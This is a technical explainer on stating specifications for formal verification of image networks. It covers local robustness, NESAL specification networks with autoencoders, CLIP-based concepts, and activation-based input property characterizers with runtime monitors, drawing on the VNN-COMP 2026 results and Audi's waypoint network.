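# Stating perceptual specifications with learned concepts: concept bottlenecks and vision-language embeddings

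## Why "pedestrian" and "stop sign" have no formula, and what a verifier needs

In formal verification of neural networks, programs search for mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour. A proof can cover every input in an infinite set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. But somebody first has to write a *specification*, a mathematical statement of what the network must do that is precise enough for a program to check.

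Networks that process camera images are hard to verify because the requirements people care about mention pedestrians, lane markings and stop signs, and nobody knows how to turn those words into conditions on pixels. Several research groups have therefore proposed using a learned component to supply the missing definition, such as a second network that recognises stop signs or a model that relates images to text.

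The running example here is the requirement that a car decelerate if a stop sign is in view. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) pose it in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* for a network that takes pictures from the car's front camera and outputs one of four commands, "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate".

### The form of a claim

A claim that a verifier can check involves a network *f*, a set *B* of inputs and a property *P*:

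for all *x* in *B*, *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

Here *f* is the *network under verification*. The *input scope* *B* is the set of inputs for which the claim should hold, and *P* is a condition on an input and the network's output for it. Any *x* in *B* that makes *P* false is a *counterexample* and refutes the claim. Many papers write the input condition and the output condition as separate formulas; *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as such a pair. In the running example, the input condition is "a stop sign is in view", which nobody can write as a formula.

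For some networks, both halves of a specification are easy to write. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between verification tools. The contest regularly includes ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions. Each network's five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so an engineer can express "the other aircraft is close" as a bound on one of them.

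An image offers no such handle. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers, none of which means anything by itself. What researchers can write for images is *local robustness*: take one photograph *x*₀ and require that every image close to it receives the same answer. With the most common measure of distance, the largest change to any single pixel value, the claim reads

for all *x* with max |*x*ᵢ − *x*₀ᵢ| ≤ ε, *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*₀).

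The input scope of local robustness is a small box around the photograph, and the property only compares outputs. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025), which presents software for writing and checking specifications, says the field concentrates on this property because it is convenient. It is often impractical or impossible to specify what a network should compute for images and text, but local robustness is well defined whatever the picture shows.

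The competition's traffic-sign problems show how little such a claim covers. They use three networks trained on photographs of German road signs in 43 classes, with three photographs per network and five values of ε per photograph, which makes 45 problems. Solving all 45 shows only how the networks behave on images very close to at most nine photographs. A stop sign seen from another angle or in the rain is outside the range of images covered by any of the problems.

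The formula above does not require the network's answer to be right. If the network classifies a stop sign in *x*₀ as a speed limit sign, the formula requires it to give the same wrong answer for nearby images. Replacing *f*(*x*₀) with a label that a person gave the photograph fixes this, but "stop sign" is then defined only by that person's judgement of one photograph, and only for images within ε of it.

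### How a solver proves or refutes a claim

Verifiers look for a counterexample. In the logical version of this method, as Xie and colleagues describe it, a program compiles the network and the property into one formula that every input satisfies exactly when the property holds. It then negates the formula and passes the negation to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which handles formulas that mix logical connectives with arithmetic. Any input that satisfies the negation is a counterexample, and if no such input exists, the property holds.

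The network's nonlinear parts make the search slow. Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, *z*), which is zero for negative *z* and equal to *z* otherwise. Once we fix which of the two pieces applies at each neuron, the whole network becomes linear. Linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, can then determine whether that case contains a counterexample. But *n* such neurons allow up to 2ⁿ cases. *Complete* methods, which always end in a proof or a counterexample given enough time, therefore scale badly. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes their computational burden to exponential running time.

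Bound propagation takes less computation. It pushes a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer and computes limits that the outputs cannot exceed. Take the toy network *f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) with *x* between −1 and 1, and the claim *f*(*x*) ≤ 1.5. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic bounds the sum by 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. Linear bounds can prove it. On this range ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2, and these add up to 1. The linear bounds are tighter because they depend on *x*, so their sum reflects that the two neurons cannot both be large at once, while interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately.

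When even the linear bounds are too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem and bounds each part separately. In the toy case, splitting at *x* = 0 switches off one ReLU in each half, so even plain intervals give the bound 1. A run ends in a proof, a counterexample, or no verdict if time runs out or the method is incomplete.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the strongest current approach combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, the winning tool of 2026, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the contest's main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. People chose these problems with such tools in mind. The vision transformers, for example, have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. A harder set consists of networks that their designer trained specifically to be provable. One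 of them classified 83.5% of its small test images correctly at ε = 2/255 of the pixel range, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0%. For the corresponding network at ε = 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) judge in their survey, *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, that most realistic state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of parameters, are still too large to verify formally. They list the lack of formal specifications as a separate obstacle, and a faster solver would not remove it.

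### Two reasons why the definition is missing

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry asked how to specify a module in an autonomous vehicle that distinguishes humans from other objects, but they offered no formula. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Seshia, Desai and colleagues said a formal specification for tasks that mimic human perception is "very hard, if not impossible" to write.

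According to Xie and colleagues, a formula for "stop sign" would have to capture, at the level of pixels, the essential features of all possible stop signs, with their positions, shapes and orientations. They point out that anyone who had such a formula could program it directly as a detector, so machine learning would be unnecessary. Engineers train vision networks for tasks where they cannot write down the rule, so more diligence would not supply the missing specification.

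The remark is slightly too strong logically, because a definition can be easy to check but hard to compute with. A formula for "stop sign" might in principle be too slow to run in a car. This exception seems to matter little for pixels, though, since nobody has even a slow formula.

Hu, Salay and colleagues write in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* that pedestrians are a socially constructed concept and that people do not agree on its definition. They may disagree, for example, about whether it includes a person pushing a bicycle, a child on a scooter, or a worker standing in a hole in the road. This problem is separate from how pedestrians look in images. Anyone writing a formula, however skilled, would have to choose one meaning, and a proof would then hold for that meaning. Stop signs have less of this problem because traffic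 law defines them, so the main difficulty is specifying how they appear in images.

Both groups looked for something else to specify. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry recommend stating requirements for the whole vehicle. For example, an emergency braking system could be required to keep the car's distance to every object above some minimum Δ whenever the car is moving. This requirement does not refer to images, but it also no longer describes the network, and proving it for a large system means dividing the work among the components. Seshia, Desai and colleagues concede that this division is difficult without a specification for each component. They can derive constraints on the network's inputs from the vehicle requirement, but these constraints guide a search for counterexamples and do not specify the network.

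The survey by Mitra and colleagues covers a more recent variant, the perception contract. It limits how far the network's estimate of some physical quantity, such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane, may be from the true value. Engineers can then prove that the rest of the vehicle is safe, assuming the network's error stays within the limit. They have to test that assumption with data because a network verifier cannot check it. The true distance is a fact about the road and does not appear in the formula for the network.

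Hu and colleagues require only that the network be robust, within limits set by human vision. If a change to an image does not affect what people see, the network's output should not change either. For one street photograph, they used a measure of visible distortion to estimate that random noise with a variance of up to 0.067 would be invisible to people. At a variance of 0.001, the object detector YOLO v4 mistook a sign for a traffic light and detected a car that it had missed in the clean image. The method gives ε a justification that it usually lacks, but it leaves "pedestrian" undefined because it only requires that the output stay the same.

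### Encoders, embeddings and CLIP

Nobody can define a stop sign in pixels, but people can train networks that recognise one fairly reliably. Splitting such a network into two parts helps show how a specification could use it. The *encoder* *e* turns an image *x* into a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers, called the image's *embedding*, and the *head* *h* turns that embedding into the output. The whole network is then *f*(*x*) = *h*(*e*(*x*)).

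The cut also gives verifiers a smaller problem, because the head is often tiny compared with the encoder. A claim about the head alone can take a set of embeddings as its input scope. Ladner and colleagues describe a problem set in the 2026 competition that does this for text. Sentences and their paraphrases are converted into embeddings of 30 numbers, and a box is drawn around each group. The task is to determine whether a small network with 128 hidden units gives every point in the box the correct class. A proof covers every vector in the box but not the encoder, so it doesn't establish which other sentences have embeddings in the box.

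Training tends to place images with similar content near each other in the embedding space, and a common measure of nearness is *cosine similarity*. For two vectors *u* and *v* it is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

the sum of the products of their entries divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and have similarity 1; (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and have similarity 0. The lowest possible value, −1, belongs to vectors in opposite directions.

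CLIP is a *vision-language model*, which means it learns from images and text together, and it places both in one embedding space. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. Its image encoder and text encoder each end in a linear map into the shared space. Each training step encodes a batch of *N* image-text pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, giving an *N* × *N* table with the true pairs on the diagonal. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities on the diagonal and lower the others.

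The program multiplies the similarities by a learned scale factor. It then treats each row of the table as a multiple-choice question about which of the *N* texts belongs to that row's image, and each column as a question about which image belongs to that column's text. The training loss is the average of the row and column errors. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each step contrasts the true pairs with more than a billion false ones.

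The resulting classifier needs only a caption for each class. To sort pictures of road signs, a user writes captions such as "a photo of a stop sign" and "a photo of a speed limit sign", and the text encoder turns each into a vector. The classifier assigns each image to the caption whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector. This requires no further training, and a user can add a class by writing another caption. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

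In this comparison, the length of the image's embedding appears in both captions' similarities to the image and cancels. This leaves a linear inequality in the embedding, which linear programming can handle directly. "More like a stop sign than like a speed limit sign" therefore has a formula, though it is over embeddings instead of pixels and relies on CLIP to measure similarity.

### Putting a detector into the specification

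The approaches in the following sections all replace the condition that nobody can define with the output of something learned. Call any property of a scene that people can name a *concept*, such as "red", "wheels" or "stop sign". A *concept detector* is a learned function that takes an image or an embedding and computes whether, or how strongly, the concept is present. A *concept predicate* is a true-or-false expression in a specification whose value comes from such a detector. With a detector *g* for stop signs, the running example becomes

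for all *x* in *B*, if *g*(*x*) = "yes", then *f*(*x*) = "decelerate".

Every symbol in this line now stands for something a program can compute. The solver must find an image in *B* on which *g* outputs "yes" and *f* outputs anything other than "decelerate", or prove that none exists.

The proposals differ mainly in where *g* comes from. Xie and colleagues train a separate specification network. Others attach a detector to an internal layer of *f*, or build *f* so that one of its layers consists of named concepts. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduces Con_spec, a specification language whose concepts are English words and whose detectors come from CLIP.

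Specifications had already used learned components for another purpose, to describe the input scope. In one problem set in the competition, a generative network produces slanted images of handwritten digits, and the claim covers every image that this network can generate from a given digit within set limits. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), most work in the field still uses specifications made of simple analytical expressions. The same work notes that when a specification contains a network, the guarantee is only as good as that network.

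The standard file format used to be an obstacle too. The formula above contains two networks, and in 2025 Alberti and colleagues complained that VNN-LIB, the competition's language for stating problems, could not express a property of several networks. Version 2.0, released in 2026, lets a specification declare more than one network. Ladner and colleagues report that every problem set in that year's main track came with a version in the new format.

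## Using a second network as the definition of a stop sign

The detector *g* in the stop-sign formula can be an ordinary neural network. Xie and colleagues call it a *specification network*, a network trained for one narrow task so that a specification can refer to its output. They designed the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language (NESAL) for stating properties that involve several networks, and adapted an existing solver to check those properties.

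### The stop-sign property in NESAL

NESAL borrows its layout from Hoare logic, a method from 1969 for reasoning about programs. A *precondition* restricts the inputs, a list of assignments runs the networks, and a *postcondition* states what must then be true of the inputs and outputs. The stop-sign property reads

{ *x*₁ = *x*₂ }

*y*₁ ← *f*(*x*₁) ∧ *y*₂ ← *g*(*x*₂)

{ *y*₂ = yes → *y*₁ = decelerate }

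The precondition gives both networks the same image, and the assignments store their outputs as *y*₁ and *y*₂. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow in the last line means "if … then". The words "yes" and "decelerate" abbreviate comparisons between numbers. For example, *f* outputs "decelerate" if that command has the highest of the network's four scores.

Both conditions can combine equations and inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". The property covers all inputs that satisfy the precondition, but the conditions cannot contain a "for all" or "there exists" of their own. A property may run the same network twice, so it can express a simple kind of fairness by requiring *f* to give the same output for two loan applicants who differ only in sex.

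The detector's mistakes change what the property requires. If *g* misses a stop sign, the condition *y*₂ = yes is false, so *f* may accelerate past the sign without violating the property. If *g* outputs "yes" for a red billboard, the property requires *f* to decelerate there too, and a solver may report a correct decision to drive on as a counterexample.

### An autoencoder as a test of realistic input

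As written, the stop-sign property covers every possible list of pixel values, and most of those lists look like noise. A counterexample made of noise doesn't help an engineer much, because the car will never encounter it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses the term *data manifold* for the inputs that a network will encounter in operation and calls this set crucial to most attempts to specify correctness. Nobody can write this set as a formula over pixels either, so Xie and colleagues use a second network here too.

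An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from them. After training on photographs of a certain kind, it usually reconstructs similar photographs well and other images badly. A large reconstruction error therefore suggests that an image is unlike the training data. If *g* is now an autoencoder and *P* is the original property, the restricted version is

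{ true } *y*₁ ← *f*(*x*) ∧ *y*₂ ← *g*(*x*) { *d*(*x*, *y*₂) ≤ ε → *P*(*x*, *y*₁) }

The precondition "true" places no limit on the input. The distance *d* measures the reconstruction error, which in the experiments is the largest difference at any single pixel. *P* has to hold only where this error is at most ε.

A toy case shows how the test works and how it can fail. Suppose images have two pixels, which are equal and between 0.2 and 0.8 in every training image. An autoencoder that averages the pixels and outputs the average twice reconstructs all the training images perfectly. It turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.5, 0.5), an error of 0.4, so a threshold of ε = 0.05 excludes that image. But the error for (50, 50) is zero, although no camera could produce such an image. A limit on pixel values would exclude this case, but nobody knows in advance which other strange images a real autoencoder reconstructs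 well, and a solver searches all of them for violations of *P*.

### Turning two networks into one formula

To check a property, Xie and colleagues translate the networks into constraints on real numbers. Every neuron *v* gets a variable *X*ᵥ for its output. For input neurons, these variables hold the pixel values. Each ReLU neuron also gets a helper variable *Y*ᵥ for the weighted sum of its inputs, which leads to three constraints:

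*Y*ᵥ = the sum of *w* · *X*ᵤ over all neurons *u* that feed into *v*, where *w* is the weight of the connection

if *Y*ᵥ ≤ 0, then *X*ᵥ = 0

if *Y*ᵥ > 0, then *X*ᵥ = *Y*ᵥ

Joining the constraints for all neurons of *f* with "and" gives a formula φ_*f*. Once the input is fixed, exactly one set of values satisfies φ_*f*, namely the values that the neurons take when *f* processes that input. The formula φ_*g* does the same for the detector. The property then becomes

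(precondition ∧ φ_*f* ∧ φ_*g*) → postcondition

and has to be true for all values of the variables. The solver receives the negation,

precondition ∧ φ_*f* ∧ φ_*g* ∧ not postcondition.

As with a single network, the property holds if this formula has no solution. Theorem 1 in the paper states that the property holds if and only if the negation is satisfiable, but this is a misprint for "unsatisfiable". The bracketed remark in the theorem, that the original formula is then valid, is correct only if the negation is unsatisfiable.

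As a small example, suppose an "image" is a single number *x* between 0 and 1 that measures how red it is. The detector has one neuron, *s* = ReLU(*x* − 0.5), and outputs "yes" if *s* ≥ 0.1. The driving network also has one neuron, *b* = ReLU(2*x* − 1.4), and decelerates if *b* > 0. The solver searches for a counterexample, which is an *x* with *s* ≥ 0.1 and *b* = 0. The first condition requires *x* ≥ 0.6 and the second requires *x* ≤ 0.7, so *x* = 0.65 is a counterexample. If we change the driving network's neuron to ReLU(2*x* − 1), *b* = 0 requires *x* ≤ 0.5, so no *x* satisfies both conditions and the property holds.

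The solver doesn't have to distinguish the detector's constraints from the others. The negation flips only the postcondition and leaves the neuron constraints unchanged, so the problem has the same form as one with a single network. Xie and colleagues could therefore build on Marabou, an existing neural network solver that at the time accepted only one network per problem. They extended its input language, added a record of which variable belongs to which network, and made it report counterexamples that involve several networks, all without substantially changing its core.

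The detector makes the search larger, because its ReLU neurons multiply the cases that a solver may have to consider. The formula also differs from the software it describes. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, which defines the competition's new language, that many solvers treat networks as functions over the real numbers, while computers run them with rounded floating-point numbers. The NESAL encoding uses real numbers too, so a property that holds by a very thin margin in the proof could fail in the car.

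### What the solver proved and refuted

Xie and colleagues tested three properties on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and on the first ten classes of the German road-sign photographs.

- P1 is a simplified stop-sign property. If the detector *g* recognises class *c*, then *f* must output *c*.
- P2 uses an autoencoder. If the reconstruction error is at most ε and *f* outputs *c*, then *f*'s confidence in *c* must exceed a threshold δ.
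- P3 compares two networks that do the same job. Their outputs may differ by at most ε on any input.

The networks were tiny, with at most about 17,000 parameters each, judging by their layer sizes. Xie and colleagues shrank the road signs to 16 by 16 pixels and gave the networks 256 inputs, one per pixel, so the inputs had no separate colour channels. For P1 on signs, *f* had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each, and the detector had three of 5 neurons each. The widest hidden layers in any experiment had 35 neurons.

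There were 2,200 tasks. Each dataset had ten tasks for P1, ten for P3 and 200 for P2, one for each combination of ten values of ε and 20 values of δ. Xie and colleagues repeated everything five times with different networks. They used a laptop and limited each task to 30 minutes.

The solver proved P1 for all the road-sign networks (50 tasks). It timed out on one P1 task for digits and found a counterexample in every other task.

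Xie and colleagues attribute the many counterexamples to the networks not having been trained to satisfy the properties. That seems right, especially for P3, since two separately trained networks would be unlikely to agree to within 0.14 on every possible input. Xie and colleagues describe P2 as requiring the network to classify realistic inputs "correctly with high confidence", but the formula doesn't require the answer to be correct, so a network that confidently mistook one sign for another could satisfy it.

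They believe P1 held for road signs because the images had such low resolution. Fewer pixels do leave fewer ways for two networks to disagree, but the experiment can't isolate this cause. The digit tasks for P1 used images at their full 28 by 28 pixels, but they also differed from the road-sign tasks in subject, and their detectors had twice as many neurons per layer.

Another possible explanation is that the road-sign detectors never output "yes", which would make the proofs vacuous. In the toy example above, a detector that required *s* ≥ 0.6 would need *x* ≥ 1.1, which is outside the allowed range, so every driving network would pass. Such small detectors could plausibly behave this way, because one that always output "no" would be right 90% of the time if the ten classes were equally common in training. Detectors that never output "yes" would also explain why a proof succeeded over an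 input scope that, as written, includes every possible image, even noise.

The paper doesn't rule this out, since Xie and colleagues report neither the accuracy of the detectors nor any road-sign image that one of them accepted. It would be easy to check, because they have published their specification networks and a single "yes" on a test photograph would show that the proof is not vacuous. For digits, the doubt doesn't arise where the solver found a counterexample to P1, because the detector has to output "yes" on any such input.

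### Do realistic counterexamples help?

A second experiment tested whether the autoencoder leads to more useful counterexamples. Xie and colleagues removed the condition on reconstruction error from P2, so the formula had to hold for all inputs, and checked it on the digit networks with the original Marabou. The counterexamples were often random noise, and the researchers couldn't find any that resembled the original data. With the autoencoder, the two counterexamples they show look much more like handwritten digits.

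The comparison rests on selected pictures, with no measure of realism and no count of how many counterexamples looked like digits. Some resemblance to digits was also guaranteed, because the formula accepts an input only if it is within ε of an image the autoencoder can produce. The autoencoder passed each digit image through a layer of only ten neurons, which limited the range of those images. The result shows that adding a network to the specification can steer the solver away from pure noise, which makes debugging easier, but it doesn't show that the accepted images are ones a person would write.

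### Who should supply the detector

A proof about *f* is only useful to someone who trusts *g*. Xie and colleagues suggest three sources of specification networks. Developers can train their own on different data from that used for *f*, preferably with a different architecture and training settings, to avoid systematic errors. Researchers and companies could share detectors in public repositories. Regulators or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV could publish reference detectors and use them to set minimum standards.

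Separate training data reduces the risk that both networks miss the same signs, though two datasets from the same sunny city would still lack the same kinds of images. The experiments seem to fall short of the advice, since Xie and colleagues don't mention separate data for *f* and *g*, and both networks in the digit experiments for P1 had three hidden layers of ten neurons.

Publishing a detector lets outsiders look for its mistakes before anyone relies on it. It also lets a manufacturer train *f* to agree with the detector, even where the detector is wrong, and then obtain a proof that *f* meets the specification.

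A regulator's detector has the clearest advantage for disputed concepts such as "pedestrian", where somebody has to choose a meaning, because the regulator would at least be accountable for the choice. But the regulator would have to express that choice through training examples, and nobody could tell by inspecting the finished network whether a person on a scooter counts as a pedestrian.

If a manufacturer has a stop-sign detector that everyone trusts, it could install the detector in the car and brake whenever the output is "yes", which would satisfy the property without any proof about *f*. Verification is more attractive when the trusted detector is too slow or needs too much computing power to run in the car, but such a detector is likely to be large, which makes the joint formula harder to solve.

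### How large a network verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have improved a lot since 2022. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, the largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 problems for this network, some of which allow changes to only one pixel and others small changes to the whole image. On a network with 3.6 million parameters that sorts small photographs into 200 classes, it solved 177 of 200 problems, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 38. Marabou was not among the 13 competing tools.

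The road-sign networks in the competition were harder to verify, even though they had only 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. No tool proved the property in any of the 45 problems. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, so the property could hold in at most nine. These networks round many of their internal values to +1 or −1 to save memory and computation, which may be part of the difficulty.

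The comparison with NESAL looks too favourable if it is based only on parameter counts. Most of the competition's image problems concern small changes to one photograph, whereas the stop-sign property covers every image, or at least every image that an autoencoder accepts. The competition's closest match is a set of problems that join two networks. The first generates an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, the second estimates the distance from that image, and the estimate must be close to the requested distance. The joined networks have up to 68 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems, eight of them with a proof. But only five numbers can vary, one for the distance and four for the surroundings, each within a small range. Proving the stop-sign property for a realistic driving network and a realistic detector, over all plausible camera images, still seems far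 beyond current methods.

### What came after NESAL

NESAL does not seem to have a direct successor, but version 2.0 of VNN-LIB has made it easier to state problems like NESAL's, which involve more than one network. Users previously had to merge the networks into one file. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not what runs in the product, and that merging prevents a solver from reusing its results across copies of the same network. An engineer could now state the stop-sign property without merging the networks, although Roy and colleagues had other uses in mind, such as comparing a network with a retrained or compressed version of itself.

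Other researchers have worked on the problems that motivated NESAL without using specification networks. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) uses *hyperproperties* to express claims that go beyond the neighbourhood of one input. A hyperproperty can relate several inputs to one another, as the fairness example does. Hyperproperties widen the range of claims that can be expressed, but they don't define a stop sign.

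In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) define each class using the network under verification. They record which of its neurons tend to be active for each class and use these activation patterns as specifications, in place of small boxes around photographs. On the digit images, they could verify a significant region of the input space with patterns that covered 84% of the data. Their method avoids training and trusting a second network, but the patterns describe how *f* itself responds to each class, so they can't independently check whether *f* has learned the right thing.

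## Reading a road property from a driving network's own late layer

A detector for a specification can be a small classifier that uses a driving network's features instead of pixels. The network computes these features from each image before it computes an output, and the classifier can use them to tell, for example, whether the road bends to the right. Cheng, Huang and colleagues proposed this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), three years before NESAL, and tried it on a network from the carmaker Audi.

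### Steering left on a right-hand bend

A *direct perception* network takes a camera image and outputs a few numbers that a controller can use to drive, such as the distance to the car in front or the next point to steer towards. A classical system first locates objects and lane markings, then computes these numbers from them. Audi's network outputs the next waypoint and orientation for the car to follow, and it runs as a standby for a classical system.

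Cheng and colleagues wanted to prove claims such as "if the road bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering strongly to the left". The output condition is easy to write as an inequality on the waypoint's position, but the input condition has no formula over pixels. The proof still needs an input condition, because steering left is correct on a left-hand bend. When Cheng and colleagues searched all possible images, they found unrealistic counterexamples of the same kind that later led Xie and colleagues to use an autoencoder.

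### The input property characterizer

The solution is a concept detector called an *input property characterizer*. People label images by whether the road bends to the right. The driving network processes these images, and a small classifier *g* learns to predict the label from the activations (the neurons' output values) at a layer close to the output.

The chosen layer divides the driving network into an encoder *e* and a head *h*, which here contains only the last few layers. Both *h* and *g* take the same activations *z* = *e*(*x*) as input. If *R* is the set of outputs that count as a risk, the claim reads

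for all *z* in *S*, if *g*(*z*) = "yes", then *h*(*z*) is not in *R*.

The input scope *S* is a set of activation vectors, and *R* is defined by linear inequalities. If a solver finds no counterexample in *S*, the driving network avoids *R* on every image whose activations lie in *S* and on which *g* outputs "yes".

To turn this into a claim about roads, Cheng and colleagues require *g* to be correct on every training image and assume it is correct on all other images too. Correctness on the training images is weak evidence for that assumption, because a large enough classifier can memorise its training labels.

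### Building the set of activations

The safest choice for *S* is the set of all possible activation vectors, since every image produces one of them. This set is usually too large because it includes combinations of values that no image produces. Bound propagation from the pixels can give a smaller set that is still guaranteed to contain the activations of every image, but the bounds may be too loose to prove anything.

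Cheng and colleagues therefore build *S* from the training images, using each neuron's smallest and largest activations as its limits. In their example, a neuron that took values between −0.1 and 0.6 in training gets the interval [−0.1, 0.6]. The proof assumes that activations in operation will also lie in *S*. This is a form of *assume-guarantee* reasoning, in which engineers prove something about one part of a system under an assumption about the rest and check the assumption separately.

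A toy example shows how the shape of *S* can determine the result. Suppose the late layer has two neurons with activations *a* and *b*, and the head computes the steering command *s* = 2*a* − *b* − 0.5, where negative values mean left. The risk is *s* ≤ −0.3, and the characterizer outputs "yes" if *a* ≥ 0.4. A training image of a left-hand bend gives activations (0.2, 0.3), and two images of right-hand bends give (0.5, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.8).

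The recorded limits form a box with *a* between 0.2 and 0.9 and *b* between 0.3 and 0.8. This box contains the point (0.4, 0.8), where the characterizer outputs "yes" and *s* is −0.5, so the claim fails. But in the training images, *b* − *a* was always between −0.1 and 0.1. If we add this limit to *S*, then *b* is at most *a* + 0.1, and *s* is at least *a* − 0.6. So *s* is at least −0.2 wherever the characterizer outputs "yes", and the claim holds.

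Cheng and colleagues found in experiments that boxes alone were often too coarse. In some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest differences between neighbouring neurons in the layer, as in the toy example.

A failed proof doesn't show that the driving network is unsafe. The solver can't determine whether any image produces the activations (0.4, 0.8), because the encoder isn't part of the formula. But the construction avoids the vacuous proofs that were a concern for the road-sign detectors in NESAL, because *S* contains the activations of every training image and the characterizer has to output "yes" on those that show a right-hand bend.

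### Checking the assumption while driving

Since the proof covers only activations in *S*, a program called a *runtime monitor* has to check every new camera image. The network computes the activations anyway, so the monitor only needs to compare them, and any recorded differences, with their limits. If a value is outside its limits, the proof doesn't apply to that image and the car needs some other protection. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) suggests reducing the car's functions or driving more conservatively.

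A warning proves that the image differs from the training data in at least one monitored value. The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence that the image resembles the training data, because an image of something entirely new may produce ordinary activations, and a box also contains many combinations of values that never occurred together in training.

Other monitors define the boundary differently. The one in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) records which neurons are on or off together. *Outside the Box* (2019) describes a classifier monitor that accepts a prediction only if the activations lie in a box built for the predicted class. The monitor in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) adds boxes for misclassified inputs and returns "uncertainty" where the two kinds of box overlap.

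False alarms can make a monitor impractical. Cheng tested a waypoint network on a laboratory race track, where small changes in lighting pushed activations outside their recorded limits. The best monitor raised a warning on 0.62% of ordinary images. He then computed how far small disturbances could move the activations for each training image, and widened the limits accordingly. This reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.125%, and the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before.

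Even the lower rate is one false alarm in 800 images. For a camera taking 30 images per second, this would average more than two false alarms per minute. Some other monitors raised no false alarms but gave few warnings when conditions changed.

### When the characterizer makes mistakes

Cheng and colleagues also consider a characterizer that is sometimes wrong. As with the stop-sign detector, the dangerous mistake is a miss, because the safety claim then places no requirement on the output. If γ is the probability that an image shows the property and the characterizer misses it, they conclude that the claim holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the driving network's output was safe on any training images the characterizer missed.

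This figure can look better than it should because γ is a share of all images, not of all bends. Suppose 2% of images show a strong right-hand bend and the characterizer misses half of them. Then γ is 1% and the guarantee is 99%, although half of the bends are unprotected. The share of bends missed would be more informative. Both numbers have to be estimated from labelled images and may differ on another road or in other weather. Cheng and colleagues report no value for γ.

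### The experiment on Audi's network

The images for the Audi experiment came from one segment of the A9 motorway in Germany and varied in weather and the car's lane. The last layers of the network used only ReLU and batch normalisation, which after training only rescales and shifts values. Cheng and colleagues could therefore translate the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable that is either 0 or 1 indicates which linear piece of a ReLU applies.

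They could prove that the network never steers to the far left when the road bends to the right, as long as the activations stay in *S*. They couldn't prove that it never steers straight ahead on such a road. They suspect that the network itself is the main reason, but the evidence doesn't settle this, since a proof can also fail because *S* contains activations that no image produces. An image of a right-hand bend on which the network steers straight would confirm their suspicion, but they don't present one.

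For some properties, they couldn't train a useful characterizer. For traffic in adjacent lanes, the classifier did little better than chance. They explain this with the information bottleneck theory, which holds that a network that reduces a large input to a small output discards information unrelated to that output. The late layer keeps information about whether the road bends because the next waypoint depends on it, but it may keep none about a car in the next lane.

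If the late layer contains no information about adjacent traffic, the head can't take that traffic into account. The network would then violate a rule such as "don't steer left if a car is on the left", unless it never steers left in such traffic for some other reason. Cheng and colleagues think that collecting more data or deliberately altering images should produce counterexamples to these properties. Moving the characterizer to an earlier layer might give it more information, but it would also put more of the network into the formula.

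Cheng and colleagues don't report run times, layer sizes, or the accuracy of the characterizers that worked. The experiment shows that the method can produce a conditional proof for an industrial network, but not how often it succeeds or how large the verified part can be.

### Cost and independence compared with two whole networks

A NESAL formula has to include both networks in full, but the formula with a characterizer contains only the head, the characterizer and the limits that define *S*. The encoder may have millions of neurons, but engineers only need to run the training images through it. The size of the camera image doesn't affect the solver, and the number of ReLU cases depends only on the layers after the cut. Cheng and colleagues give no run times, so it is unclear how much faster their method is.

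Part of the saving comes from proving less. The stop-sign property in NESAL covers every possible image, while the motorway proof covers only images whose activations lie in *S*, which the car checks while driving. Counterexamples are also less useful, because the solver returns a list of activations that may not come from any image, whereas a NESAL solver returns an image that an engineer can look at.

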